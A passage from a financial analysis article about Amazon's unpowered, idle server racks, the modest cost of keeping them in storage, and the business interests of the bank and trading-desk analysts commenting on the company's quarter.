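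The lack of power explains why the racks were idle, but it doesn't prove that a customer was waiting for each one. Amazon hasn't said how many of the racks it had already sold. Marcus's doubt would be much stronger if the sites got power and the racks still generated no revenue.

The direct cost to shareholders of keeping racks in storage is small. If servers last five years, each month in a warehouse uses up a sixtieth of their life. Amazon could have had at most about $11 billion of racks in storage at the end of October, which would put the cost at roughly $180 million a month, compared with an operating profit of over $9 billion a month. The racks matter to investors mainly as a sign that Amazon may be slow to turn its spending into revenue.

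### Who the analysts work for

Few of these people are disinterested. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Jefferies are investment banks. They earn fees when companies sell shares and bonds, and they also trade those securities. Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, and several AI companies want to go public, so banks have reason to stay on friendly terms with the industry. US rules separate research analysts from the bankers who arrange these deals, but an analyst who publishes a harsh report can still lose access to a company's executives.

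Privorotsky and Favuzza work on trading desks rather than in research departments. A bank can earn money whether its trading clients buy or sell, so the two men have less reason to sound optimistic about Amazon. Bernstein also earns money from investors' trades, while Man Group manages investments and may profit or lose from the shares its strategist discusses.

These interests don't lead everyone to the same view. Thill and Favuzza both work for Jefferies, but on the same evening one called Amazon's quarter mostly weak while the other praised its AWS forecast.
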